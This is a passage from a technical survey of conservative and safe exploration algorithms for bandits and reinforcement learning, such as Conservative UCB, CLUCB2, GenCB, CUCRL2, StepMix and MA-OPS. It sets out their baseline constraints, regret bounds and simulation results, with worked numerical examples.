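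In the theorem, not knowing μ0 changes the 6 to a 7 and adds a term for the baseline, 4L/Δ0 + Δ0, to the first sum. The regret still has the same order, but the effect can be large in practice. In the example with the simple width, the algorithm would play the baseline in about 4,900 of the first 10,000 rounds instead of 1,590, because it computes the minimum from an upper bound that stays well above 0.5.

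The algorithm can also satisfy a constraint on expected reward instead of one that holds with high probability. Wu and colleagues do this by setting δ to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and making α slightly smaller to cover the rare runs in which the bounds fail. With 10,000 rounds, α only needs to fall from 0.1 to 0.0999.

### Simulations

The experiments used the same five arms as the earlier examples, with mean rewards of 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for the best alternative and 0.4 for the rest. Wu and colleagues tested different values of α with 10,000 rounds per run, then fixed α at 0.1 and ran up to 100,000 rounds. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each result and set δ to 1/n.

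Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached 0. With α fixed at 0.1, its average regret per round eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. Not knowing μ0 made a relatively small difference, and part of it came from having to learn μ0 rather than from the safety constraint. The version that knew μ0 did better even at α = 1, where there is no constraint.

They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm that Tor Lattimore designed to favour one arm over a planned period. As Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, describes it, the user sets a target Bi for the worst-case regret relative to each arm. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest value of

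observed average + exploration bonus − Bi/n.

An arm with a smaller target has a smaller handicap, so the algorithm plays it more readily. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the settings used by Wu and colleagues give the baseline a target of 143 and a handicap of 0.014, and each alternative a target of 280 and a handicap of 0.028.

Unbalanced MOSS had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds because its handicap barely delayed exploration. After one trial of an alternative, the exploration bonus is more than 5, while the handicap is 0.028. The handicap matters only later, when the bonuses are small and the arms look similar. The method also requires μ0 in advance to set the targets, and its guarantee allows regret of up to 252 times the target.

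These simulations covered only one set of means, and the regret added by the constraint can vary. In 2026 experiments on learning from preferences, Deb and colleagues added the same kind of constraint to two existing algorithms. The first conservative version had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, while always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of that conservative version. The second conservative version had 2.69 times the regret of its counterpart, which violated the constraint for about the first 190 rounds and initially earned 86% of the baseline's reward.

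The second conservative algorithm never fell below 101.4% of the baseline's reward, so it was more cautious than the constraint required. The learner in these experiments shows the user two options at a time, and the constraint counts only the better one. The learner can therefore show a poor option without using any of the budget, if the other is good.

### Expected revenue and actual revenue

Conservative UCB calculates its budget from expected rewards, but a company pays its bills with the revenue it actually receives. A conference reviewer raised this objection to the paper by Wu and colleagues. The reviewer was "not convinced at all" by the Zonlex story and wanted the constraint to apply to actual rewards.

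*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) adopted that constraint. Its method, GenCB, adds up the rewards received so far and counts the next trial's reward as zero. If the total would still meet the minimum, GenCB plays the arm chosen by an ordinary bandit algorithm. Otherwise it plays the baseline. The constraint holds with certainty because the calculation contains no estimates.

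In the running example with clicks as rewards, the first trial again comes in round 10. If the visitor clicks, the total is 5.5. The minimum is 4.95 for 11 rounds and 5.4 for 12, so the algorithm can make two more trials immediately, even if both fail. Conservative UCB would have to play the baseline nine more times, because a single click gives almost no information about the arm's mean.

The stricter guarantee therefore leads to less caution. Du and colleagues prove that the regret added by the constraint does not grow with the number of rounds. They also compare GenCB with Conservative UCB on problems with 24 to 144 alternatives, a baseline reward of 0.7, and α between 0.05 and 0.15. GenCB plays the baseline less often and has significantly lower regret.

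The method assumes that the baseline gives the same known reward every time, but a website's reward usually varies. If the reward stays within a known range, the algorithm can be adjusted to use that range, but its guarantee is then certain only if the range is correct.

### Rewards that follow no fixed pattern

All these results assume that each arm has a fixed mean reward. In the adversarial setting, an opponent may choose the rewards of the alternatives in every round, knowing the learner's method but not its random choices. A guarantee against such an opponent also covers rewards that drift or change suddenly.

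Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline's reward is a fixed μ0 and use the same kind of check as GenCB. Their method follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm whenever the rewards so far would meet the minimum even if the next one were 0. The constraint always holds, but the regret is higher. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after t rounds is at most c√t, the surplus αμ0 · t is certain to be at least that large only after about c²/(αμ0)² rounds, and the proof treats all earlier rounds as lost.

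The penalty therefore grows with 1/(αμ0)², which is 400 in the running example, compared with 20 for fixed means. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, their formula puts the penalty at about 65 million, too large to be a useful limit over that period. They could not tell whether the algorithm, the proof or the problem itself caused the larger penalty. Lattimore's adversarial algorithm has lower regret, but it protects the baseline only at the end of the planned period.

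More recent work gets a stronger result by using a baseline that already explores. Lattimore had shown that when the baseline always plays the same arm, a learner that keeps its total loss below a constant cannot learn much about the other arms. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, instead assume a random baseline that plays every arm with at least some probability p, so its ordinary plays provide information about all the arms.

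The algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner, giving the learner a very small weight at first. When it estimates from its records that the baseline is doing much worse than the best fixed arm, it restarts the learner with double the weight. In the first phase, the mixture can lose about 1 unit relative to the baseline, and the phase ends only when the mixture has gained an estimated 1 unit. The second phase risks 2 units and ends with a gain of 2, the third risks 4, and so on. After gains of 1, 2 and 4, a loss of 8 in the fourth phase leaves a total loss of 1.

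On average over its random choices, the algorithm loses at most 1 unit to the baseline, and its regret against the best arm is roughly √T/p after T rounds. The factor 1/p makes the regret limit large for most existing systems. If the baseline gives some arm only 1% of its plays, the limit is 100 times larger. The method also needs to know the number of rounds in advance.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removed that requirement. Its algorithm, DUET, chooses combinations of items, such as the roads that make up a route, and observes the loss from each item chosen. Every road must be on some route the baseline uses, but the baseline need not use every route. A second test restarts the learner with a smaller weight if its estimated regret exceeds an allowance. The average loss relative to the baseline then grows only logarithmically with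 time. DUET's regret against the best route grows roughly like √T against an adversary, and much more slowly when losses have fixed averages and one route is best.

Hu and colleagues contrast DUET's guarantee with the 2016 constraint, which holds with high probability over every round of a single run. DUET's guarantee concerns the average over many possible runs at any given time, so a company could still lose far more than the average in its one run.

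## Contextual decisions, tighter tests and periodic checks

Conservative UCB keeps a separate confidence interval for each arm, so it has to try every arm many times. A website with thousands of pages and many kinds of visitors can't do that. Contextual methods describe each action by a list of numbers called features, some of which can describe the visitor. They assume a single rule links features to rewards, so a trial of one action also provides evidence about similar actions.

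### Learning about many actions at once

Kazerouni and colleagues assume that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d features, with the same unknown weights for every action. Their algorithm, Conservative Linear UCB (CLUCB), estimates the weights by least squares and draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions with more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights in every round.

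Suppose Zonlex describes each page by its share of news and its share of sport. It has shown an all-news page 100 times and an all-sport page four times. For a page with news share x1 and sport share x2, the confidence interval is the estimated reward plus or minus

β × √( x1²/(1 + 100) + x2²/(1 + 4) ),

where β sets the size of the ellipsoid. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, δ is 0.01, and the weights and features are suitably scaled, β is about 1.43. The interval then extends 0.14 on either side of the estimate for the news page and 0.64 for the sport page. For a page with 90% news and 10% sport, it also extends only 0.14, even if Zonlex has never shown that page. Conservative UCB would have to count the first trial of such a page as earning nothing.

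In each round, CLUCB finds the action with the highest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid allow. It plays this action only if

reward from baseline rounds + lowest possible total from exploratory rounds ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned in all rounds so far.

The exploratory total includes the proposed action, and its lowest possible value comes from the worst weights in the current ellipsoid. If the test fails, CLUCB plays the baseline's action. The basic version assumes that the learner sees the context and knows the baseline's expected reward in it. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) studies a learner that knows only how likely each context is.

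### Why the cost stops growing

Suppose the baseline always earns at least r in expectation and is always worse than the best action by at least Δ. Consider the last round in which CLUCB played the baseline. Let N0 be the number of earlier baseline rounds and m the number of exploratory rounds, including the one the test has just rejected. The failed test implies that

α · r · N0 < C√m − (Δ + αr) · m,

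where C depends on the noise and the number of features, and grows only logarithmically with m.

The left-hand side is the surplus from the baseline rounds. The term C√m covers the uncertainty about the exploratory actions. CLUCB chose each of them because its upper bound was at least as high as the best action's true reward, so it can fall short of the best action by no more than the width of its interval. Each trial narrows the ellipsoid, so the widths add up to only about √m. The last term is the amount by which the best action would have exceeded the required minimum, and it grows in proportion to m. Once m is large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the test can't fail. The number of baseline rounds therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs.

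The proven bound on Conservative UCB's extra regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Du and colleagues point out that CLUCB's bound on extra regret stays constant only if δ is fixed. If the user sets δ to 1/n for n rounds, as researchers often do, CLUCB's bound also grows logarithmically.

The limit is also very large. It is about 100 million baseline rounds with four features, unit noise, δ = 0.01, and the earlier example's baseline reward of 0.5, gap of 0.1 and α of 0.1. In simulations with 100 actions and four features, CLUCB needed far fewer. It followed the baseline at first, and in the earliest rounds it had less regret than the ordinary linear learner, which tried some very poor actions. Over 40,000 rounds, CLUCB's average regret per round approached the ordinary learner's, and it did so sooner when α was larger.

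### Why the learner stays with the baseline too long

A learner that could check the constraint exactly would have almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, as the simulation by Garcelon and colleagues showed. Most of the delay must therefore come from loose estimates of the budget. Their algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes to reduce it. (Kazerouni and colleagues used the same name for a different algorithm, their version of CLUCB for an unknown baseline.)

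One change is to the estimate of past rewards. Conservative UCB adds up a separate lower bound for each arm, which allows for every arm's estimate being too high at once. CLUCB2 adds up the rewards it received in exploratory rounds and subtracts a single allowance for luck:

σ√(2mL) + 2L/3, with L = ln(3m²/δ),

where σ is the noise level. Suppose a learner has tried each of four arms 100 times, with unit noise and δ = 0.01. The separate bounds subtract about 252 from the total, while the single allowance subtracts 131, because good luck on some trials offsets bad luck on others. The proposed action still needs its own lower bound, since its reward isn't known yet.

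CLUCB already bounds a single total, but its ellipsoid has to allow for errors in all d weights, so the amount it subtracts grows roughly with √d. With 35 features, noise of 0.1 and 10,000 exploratory rounds, CLUCB subtracts about 300 and CLUCB2 about 86. CLUCB2's advantage can disappear when there are few features, as in the news and sport example, where CLUCB would subtract 14.5 and CLUCB2 15.6. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove CLUCB2's bound is always tighter.

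The other change is to the choice of action. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the required minimum is 0.45 per round, and the learner has a verified budget of 0.12:

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Budget afterwards, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

CLUCB tests only action A, which fails, so it plays the baseline. The fallback that Wu and colleagues recommended would play C, which has the highest lower bound. CLUCB2 plays B, which has the highest upper bound of the actions that pass. C is certainly better than the baseline, but B might be much better, and trying B provides more information. If no passing action has an upper bound above the baseline's reward, CLUCB2 plays the baseline.

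Garcelon and colleagues tested the multi-armed version on 70 random problems with ten arms, running each for a million rounds with α = 0.05 and the fourth-best arm as the baseline. Even on the problem where their method had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB, the new bound alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. The fallback to the highest lower bound was much less effective than the new choice of action. The average result over the 70 problems was close to the best result.

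In linear problems with 30 actions and 100 features, the smallest reduction was 38%, and nearly all of it came from the new choice of action. The proven regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's, so the evidence for the improvement is mainly experimental.

They also used the Jester dataset of joke ratings. The learner had to find out which of 40 jokes a new user liked, with the user's tenth-favourite joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. After 100,000 rounds, CLUCB2's regret was less than half of CLUCB's. The test was partly artificial, because no real user would rate that many jokes and the researchers generated the rewards from a linear model fitted to the ratings, with added noise, so the linear assumption was guaranteed to hold.

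### When the baseline is uncertain too

When the baseline's reward is unknown, the usual test compares a lower bound for the exploratory actions with an upper bound for the baseline. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that this can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a new action is identical to the baseline, and the learner knows only that their common reward is between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires only 90% of the baseline's reward, so the action adds at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the budget. The usual test instead calculates 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the action seems to use up budget.

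Cheng's test bounds the difference between the two actions directly, using the same weights for both. An extended version also recalculates the budget from all past exploratory rounds with the current ellipsoid, and keeps the earlier figure if that is higher. Cheng simulated 200 rounds with five features and α = 0.05, after 20 earlier observations that came either from varied actions or from the baseline alone. The table gives the share of rounds in which each method played the baseline:

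| Test | Varied records | Baseline records only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, never recalculated | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, recalculated as in CLUCB | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Direct difference, never recalculated | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Direct difference, recalculated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

If the only records come from the baseline, the ellipsoid is long in every direction the baseline doesn't explore. The learner therefore has to correct its early, pessimistic estimates as it learns more, as well as bound the difference. With only these records, the last method earned 1.9% more than the baseline, compared with 2.7% for an unconstrained learner.

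None of the constrained methods broke the constraint, while the unconstrained learner did so in 16.4% of runs with baseline records only. But 256 runs per setting cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. The simulated rewards also followed the linear model exactly, and the learner knew the noise level.

### Checking less often

A manager may look at the results only every few days, so Garcelon and colleagues also studied a constraint that has to hold only once every T rounds. Before each exploratory action, their algorithm tests whether the constraint would still hold at the next check if the learner played this action and then the baseline until then.

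With a baseline reward of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a check every 100 rounds, the learner can try ten unknown actions immediately. Even if all ten earn nothing, the remaining 90 rounds on the baseline will earn 45, exactly the required minimum. If the constraint applied in every round, the first trial would come in round 10, and the tenth in round 100 if the earlier ones showed nothing. Periodic checks therefore let the learner use what it learns much sooner, but the total reward can fall far below the minimum between checks.

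The constraint has almost no effect when the interval between checks is long enough for the total permitted loss to cover the largest loss that exploration is likely to cause. For example, if an idealised learner has regret 2√m after m rounds and the baseline gap is 0.1, its total reward is never more than 10 below the baseline's. The constraint permits a loss of 0.05 per round, so a check every 200 rounds would never restrict this learner. A real learner needs longer intervals because it can't calculate its losses exactly. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra term in the regret bound disappears when T is large enough, but in the earlier example with four features, T must exceed ten billion rounds.

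The experiments were more encouraging. In multi-armed problems with 20,000 rounds, the extra regret compared with UCB shrank as T grew. On the joke ratings, with intervals of 5,000 to 12,000 rounds, the learner first explored like the unconstrained one, then returned to the baseline in time for the check. Its regret approached the unconstrained learner's as the intervals grew.

The learner needs to know the shortest possible interval between checks. If a check can come at any time, the constraint must again hold in every round. Some papers, such as *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), are stricter and apply the limit to each action, so earlier gains can't offset a poor choice.

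### Counting the reward actually received

CLUCB2 uses the rewards it has received only to estimate what it could have expected to earn, so it must subtract an allowance for luck. GenCB applies the constraint to the received rewards themselves, so it subtracts nothing. Du and colleagues, who proposed GenCB, have in mind cases such as a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt and can't accept even a small chance of failure. A high-probability method could use a tiny δ, but this would widen its confidence bounds and increase its regret.

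GenCB can be added to any standard bandit algorithm, including linear ones. The proof that its extra regret stops growing is similar to the one for CLUCB but has an additional term of about √m for the difference between received and expected rewards. In linear problems with five to nine features and α between 0.01 and 0.03, GenCB played the baseline less often than CLUCB and had lower regret.

An algorithm can satisfy this constraint on received rewards and still violate the one on expected rewards. In the earlier example, one click in round 10 let GenCB try the new page again immediately. If visitors click that page only 10% of the time, the expected total after 11 rounds is 4.7, below the required 4.95, although the received total is at least 5.5. A company that needs cash might accept this, but one that cares about the typical quality of its pages might not.

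### Learning from preferences

All these methods rely on a reward for each action, whereas a dueling bandit learner gets only the user's preference between two items. Deb and colleagues prove that CLUCB's test can fail completely in this setting. Comparisons show how much better one item is than another but not how good either is, so the ellipsoid never narrows in the direction that determines the overall level.

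Their counterexample has two items per round, and the baseline always picks the worse one, so every possible pair is safe. But CLUCB's test allows for weights under which all the items are nearly worthless. With α = 0.05, the test sends the learner back to the baseline in at least 47.5% of rounds, however long the learner runs, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Deb and colleagues instead score each item by its probability of beating the best available one. The best item scores 0.5, and the constraint sums the better item's score from each pair. If a candidate pair is on average at most c less useful than the best item, the better of the two scores at least 0.5 − c/4. The learner can estimate c from comparisons alone. Any pair with c at most 2α passes the test, even when the budget is empty.

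They also changed the fallback, because showing the baseline's item against itself would produce a coin flip and teach the learner nothing. Their algorithm for linear problems instead pairs the baseline's item with the promising item whose comparison would be most informative. This is safe because only the better item in the pair counts. For other kinds of problems, a second algorithm replaces the ellipsoid with a limit on the total error of an online prediction method.

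They ran each algorithm for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems. The safety ratio in the table is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, averaged over the problems:

| | Linear | General |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |

The extra regret was largest when the constraint was tight. In the general problems, the conservative learner matched or outperformed the unconstrained one when α was at least 0.05 or there were only ten items to choose from.

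The safety theorems don't cover these runs, because the researchers tuned the confidence widths on separate problems. In the linear case, the conservative learner used only 5% of the width that the theory requires. With the full width, it would have approved fewer candidates and stayed with the baseline longer, so its regret would have been higher than the measured 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's.

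## Multi-step tasks and guarantees for every round

In a Markov decision process, a bad choice can both lose reward and leave the system in a worse state. A manager who orders too little stock this month will have empty shelves next month, even after returning to the usual ordering rule. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the exploration budget to such tasks.

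### Why the budget is harder to track

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step and α is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.45 per step. A new policy earns nothing during the ten steps it takes to reach high-reward states, then earns 0.6 per step from there on. After 20 steps it has earned 6, below the minimum of 9. A test based on its long-run average of 0.6 would put its total at 12 and find no violation.

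Returning to the baseline is also a less reliable remedy. Suppose an experiment leaves the system in a state from which the baseline needs five steps without reward to recover. The budget falls by 0.45 per step, or 2.25 in total, and the baseline needs another 45 ordinary steps, each adding 0.05, to make up the loss.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore had to decide what the constraint should compare. They rejected long-run averages for the reason above. Comparing the rewards received would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. Averaging over many runs of the algorithm would be ideal, but the learner sees only one run and can't estimate that average well. They settled on the expected total reward, from the original starting state, of the sequence of policies chosen in that run. At every step, this must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would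 have earned.

### The test before each episode

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps the same policy for a stretch of steps called an episode. Each episode can be at most one step longer than the last. At the start of each one, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from all the records, and put a confidence interval around each estimate. Every model within the intervals counts as plausible.
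2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any plausible model.
3. Calculate the lowest long-run average, g, that this policy could have in any plausible model. Also calculate an allowance, b, for the effect of starting in a bad state.
4. Run the policy if the constraint would still hold at the end of the episode. Otherwise run the baseline.

Over T steps, a policy's expected reward is at least T · g − b, apart from a small calculation error. Let g0 and b0 be the baseline's long-run average and allowance, which the algorithm knows. The test in step 4 then requires

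Σ [ T · (g − (1 − α)g0) − b ] ≥ (1 − α)b0,

where the sum covers all past episodes and the proposed one. The published formula leaves out the factor 1 − α for past episodes, but the derivation requires it. Without it, running the baseline could never build up a budget.

The allowances make the budget grow slowly. In a simulated inventory problem, g0 was 0.565 and b0 was 0.651. With α = 0.05, each baseline step adds 0.028 to the budget, but each baseline episode subtracts 0.651, so an episode must last at least 24 steps to increase the budget.

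Over n steps, the algorithm's regret grows like √n, as it does without the constraint. But the number of baseline steps may also grow like √n, whereas in a bandit it grows at most logarithmically. The proof assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, which excludes problems where an action can do irreversible damage. The bound also depends on the longest average time that any policy would take to get from one state to another. The bound for an ordinary optimistic learner depends only on the time under the quickest policy, because the learner doesn't use a lower bound on a policy's value. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid these drawbacks.

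Tasks of fixed length that always restart from the same state are much closer to bandits. Each run counts as one round, and the number of baseline runs grows only logarithmically.

In the inventory simulation, a manager with room for six items decided each month how many to order. The best policy earned 0.603 per month and the baseline 0.565. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then alternated between it and new policies, and finally behaved like the unconstrained learner. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained learner often did so in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The theorem would not have predicted this success, because its limit on baseline steps is in the billions for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The simulated version also recalculated the value of past policies as data accumulated, which improves the budget estimate but invalidates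 the regret proof.

### Why an untried arm may stay untried

A cumulative budget lets an algorithm offset losses in the current round with gains from earlier rounds. This may suit a company, but a patient who receives a bad treatment doesn't benefit from earlier patients' recoveries. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) therefore requires the expected reward to exceed a threshold in every round, with high probability.

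For unrelated arms, this requirement can make learning impossible. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the threshold is 0.45, and the only other arm has an unknown mean between 0 and 1. If that mean is 0, a single play breaks the constraint, so the probability that the learner ever plays the arm can be at most δ. The same bound holds if the mean is 0.6, because the learner's data are the same in both cases until it plays the arm. With a mean of 0.6 and δ = 0.05, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at least 950, compared with 1,000 for never exploring.

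Safe exploration requires identifying catastrophic actions without trying them, which *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls a "fundamental obstacle." Researchers avoid this obstacle by adding assumptions or weakening the guarantee.

One possible assumption is prior knowledge of how rewards are distributed. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) requires each round's expected reward, given the prior and the data so far, to exceed a threshold. If the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.5 and an alternative's mean is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, its expected reward is 0.5, so the learner may try it. The constraint holds on average over the prior, but half of such arms have means below the threshold.

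The guarantee can also average over the learner's own random choices. A learner that plays the untried arm with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise earns at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, whatever the arm is worth, so it can explore from the first round. But about one patient in ten still receives an untested treatment, and the guarantee applies to a patient's expected outcome only before the learner randomly chooses the treatment.

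Safe trials can also provide evidence about untried actions if the learner knows how the actions are related. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study the general case in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Their learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe and adds others once the data show that they are safe too. The paper defines a measure of how much reward a learner must give up to learn about the constraint while choosing only from this set. If this measure stays large on average, no safe algorithm can bring its regret per round down to zero. When the constraint is linear in the action's features, their algorithm's regret grows only like √n over n rounds, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

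### Small deviations from a baseline action

In linear problems, a learner can explore by changing the baseline action slightly. This changes the reward only slightly and provides information about the unknown weights. Khezeli and Bitar note that this works only if the threshold is strictly below the baseline's reward, since otherwise even a tiny change might break the constraint.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, calculate how large the change can be. They require every action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline action's reward, r0. Their cautious action is

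(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random direction,

where the random direction is a list of numbers with length 1. If the unknown weights have length at most S, the random direction by itself would earn at least −S. The mixed action therefore earns at least r0 − ρ(r0 + S), which meets the requirement if

ρ ≤ αr0/(r0 + S).

If the baseline's reward varies, the formula uses its lowest possible value in the numerator and its highest in the denominator.

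In one simulation, an action consists of two settings. The baseline sets them to 0.6 and 0.5, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so the baseline's expected reward r0 is 0.5. With α = 0.2 and S = 1, the reward floor is 0.4 and ρ is 0.067. The mixed actions earn about 0.47 on average, so exploring gives up little reward.

Such small deviations also provide little information. In this example, about 450 of them provide as much information about a direction the baseline never tests as a single deviation of length 1. Halving α halves the permitted length and quarters the information from each deviation.

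The method also requires any mixture of two permitted actions to be permitted. This may be true of drug doses, but a website usually can't show 93% of one page and 7% of another.

Moradipari and colleagues use these mixed actions in an algorithm called SCLTS, which takes these steps in each round:

1. Estimate the weights and draw a confidence ellipsoid around them, as CLUCB does.
2. List the actions that meet the floor for every set of weights in the ellipsoid.
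3. Draw a random set of weights near the estimate, and find the listed action with the highest reward under those weights.
4. Play that action if the data cover every direction well enough. Otherwise, or if the list is empty, play a mixed action.

The coverage condition in step 4 ensures that the best action is on the list. The best action exceeds the floor by at least the baseline gap plus αr0, which is 0.24 in the example. Once the data rule out an error of that size, the best action must pass. A second algorithm, SCLUCB, replaces the random weights in step 3 with the most optimistic ones.

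The researchers prove that the number of rounds in which SCLTS plays mixed actions grows only logarithmically, while the proof for Khezeli and Bitar's earlier algorithm allowed growth like √n. The total regret of both new algorithms still grows like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. In simulations with α = 0.2, both new algorithms had lower and more consistent regret than the earlier one.

The coverage condition is demanding. In the two-setting example, it requires evidence equal to at least 68 deviations of length 1 in every direction, or more than 30,000 mixed rounds. The simulated learner moved on to better actions within 3,000 rounds, so it apparently used a looser condition. It stayed above the floor throughout, but the theorem does not cover looser conditions.

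### Floors for whole episodes

When one patient's treatment involves many decisions, it is natural to apply the guarantee to the whole course of treatment. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the policy used in every episode to have a value at or above a fixed floor, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning period. Episodes have a fixed length and always start in the same state.

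Their algorithm, StepMix, finds an optimistic policy and then forms a series of compromises with the baseline. Each compromise follows the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy after that. StepMix calculates a lower bound on the value of each one. Suppose an episode has three steps and the floor is 2.2:

| Steps on the baseline | Steps on the optimistic policy | Lower bound on value |
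|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

The least conservative compromise policy that meets the floor of 2.2 follows the baseline for two steps and has a lower bound of 2.3. StepMix mixes it with the policy that follows the baseline for only one step, which has a lower bound of 1.9. The two policies differ only in the second step. Giving the riskier one a weight of (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 1.9) = 0.25 makes the mixture's lower bound exactly 2.2. The learner therefore follows the baseline in the first step, takes the optimistic action with probability 0.25 in the second, and follows the optimistic policy in the third. If there are too few data for even the baseline's lower bound to reach the floor, StepMix runs the baseline.

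A simpler version, EpsMix, chooses between the two complete policies at the start of each episode. In the example, it would run the optimistic policy with probability (2.5 − 2.2)/(2.5 − 1.2) = 0.23. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen policy may be below the floor, since the guarantee holds only for the average over the random choice. StepMix partly shares this limitation, because its floor also applies to an average over the random action in the mixed step.

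Let m be the baseline's margin, meaning the difference between its value and the floor. Li and colleagues prove that the constraint adds only a fixed amount to the regret, apart from logarithmic factors. For H steps, S states and A actions, this amount is on the order of

H³SA · Δ0 · (1/m² + S/m).

Earlier methods for general constraints had regret that grew like √K/m over K episodes, so a small margin m slowed learning throughout. The fixed amount can still be large. In a problem with five states, five actions and three steps, with Δ0 and m both 0.2, it is 6,750, ignoring constants and logarithms. The baseline would take about 34,000 episodes to accumulate that much regret.

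In simulations of this size, neither algorithm broke the constraint in any setting, while an unconstrained learner broke it in early episodes. In another test, the two algorithms had much lower regret than the earlier method DOPE, even though DOPE left the baseline sooner. Another earlier method, OptPess-LP, never left the baseline.

StepMix can also learn its baseline from previously recorded trajectories. The theorem requires roughly H⁵SA/c² of them, where c is half the margin by which the policy that produced them exceeds the floor. In the simulations, no policy could earn more than 3 and the floor was 2.2, so c was at most 0.4. The formula therefore gives at least 38,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers used 5,000 and 8,000, and this hardly affected performance.

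### Finding a safer fallback

The margin also matters when the constraint concerns something other than reward, such as side effects. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study a learner that must keep the expected cost of every episode below a limit. Like EpsMix, it chooses at random between the baseline and an exploratory policy. The probability of choosing the baseline is

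(u − limit)/(u − baseline's cost),

where u is an upper bound on the exploratory policy's expected cost.

Suppose the limit is one side effect per course of treatment and u is 2.9. If the baseline causes 0.9 side effects on average, its margin is 0.1, and the learner can explore in only 5% of episodes. If the baseline causes 0.4 on average, its margin is 0.6, and the learner can explore in 24%.

Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore starts by looking for a policy with a wider margin, even if it earns less, and then uses that policy as its new fallback. It respects the limit during the search by mixing in the original baseline. If the widest possible margin is m*, it finds a policy with at least half that margin in about 1/(m · m*) episodes. Its regret over K episodes is then on the order of

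√K/m* + 1/(m · m*),

compared with √K/m for a learner that keeps the original baseline. With margins of 0.1 and 0.6 and 10,000 episodes, these expressions come to about 183 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on the two margins, apart from logarithmic factors.

### A separate budget for each episode

A floor on an episode's total value still lets a good later decision make up for a harmful earlier one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out. At each step, they compare the action with the baseline's choice in the same state, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. If the action is worse, the difference is added to the episode's "reward deficit", which better actions don't reduce. An action that loses 2 followed by one that gains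 3 therefore leaves a deficit of 2. The deficit must not exceed a set budget, η, in any episode.

The baseline also improves over time. After each episode, the learner updates it to the policy with the best pessimistic value estimates given all the data so far. If the learner discovers a better treatment, later patients must receive that treatment or one only slightly worse.

Xu and colleagues say that learning under this constraint is impossible without further assumptions. They assume that any policy can get from any state to any other within half an episode on average, and that no single action adds more than η/2 to the deficit. The learner can then explore until its estimate of the deficit exceeds η/2 and switch to the baseline, because the last exploratory action can't take the total above η. A hospital using this method would have to assume that no single dose can do more than half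 the permitted harm, which it would want to establish first if some doses might be fatal.

Another flaw in the simple version of this rule is that a learner that always explores at the start of an episode may use up its budget by the third day of a ten-day treatment and never learn about the last week. The algorithm therefore records the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state and then resumes exploring. It joins these exploratory pieces until they make up one full episode.

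The regret grows at the same rate as the unconstrained learner's. The researchers call the regret added by the constraint "negligible", but their formula does not support this for problems of moderate size. With ten steps, 25 states and η = 1, the term for the constraint is thousands of times the ordinary term.

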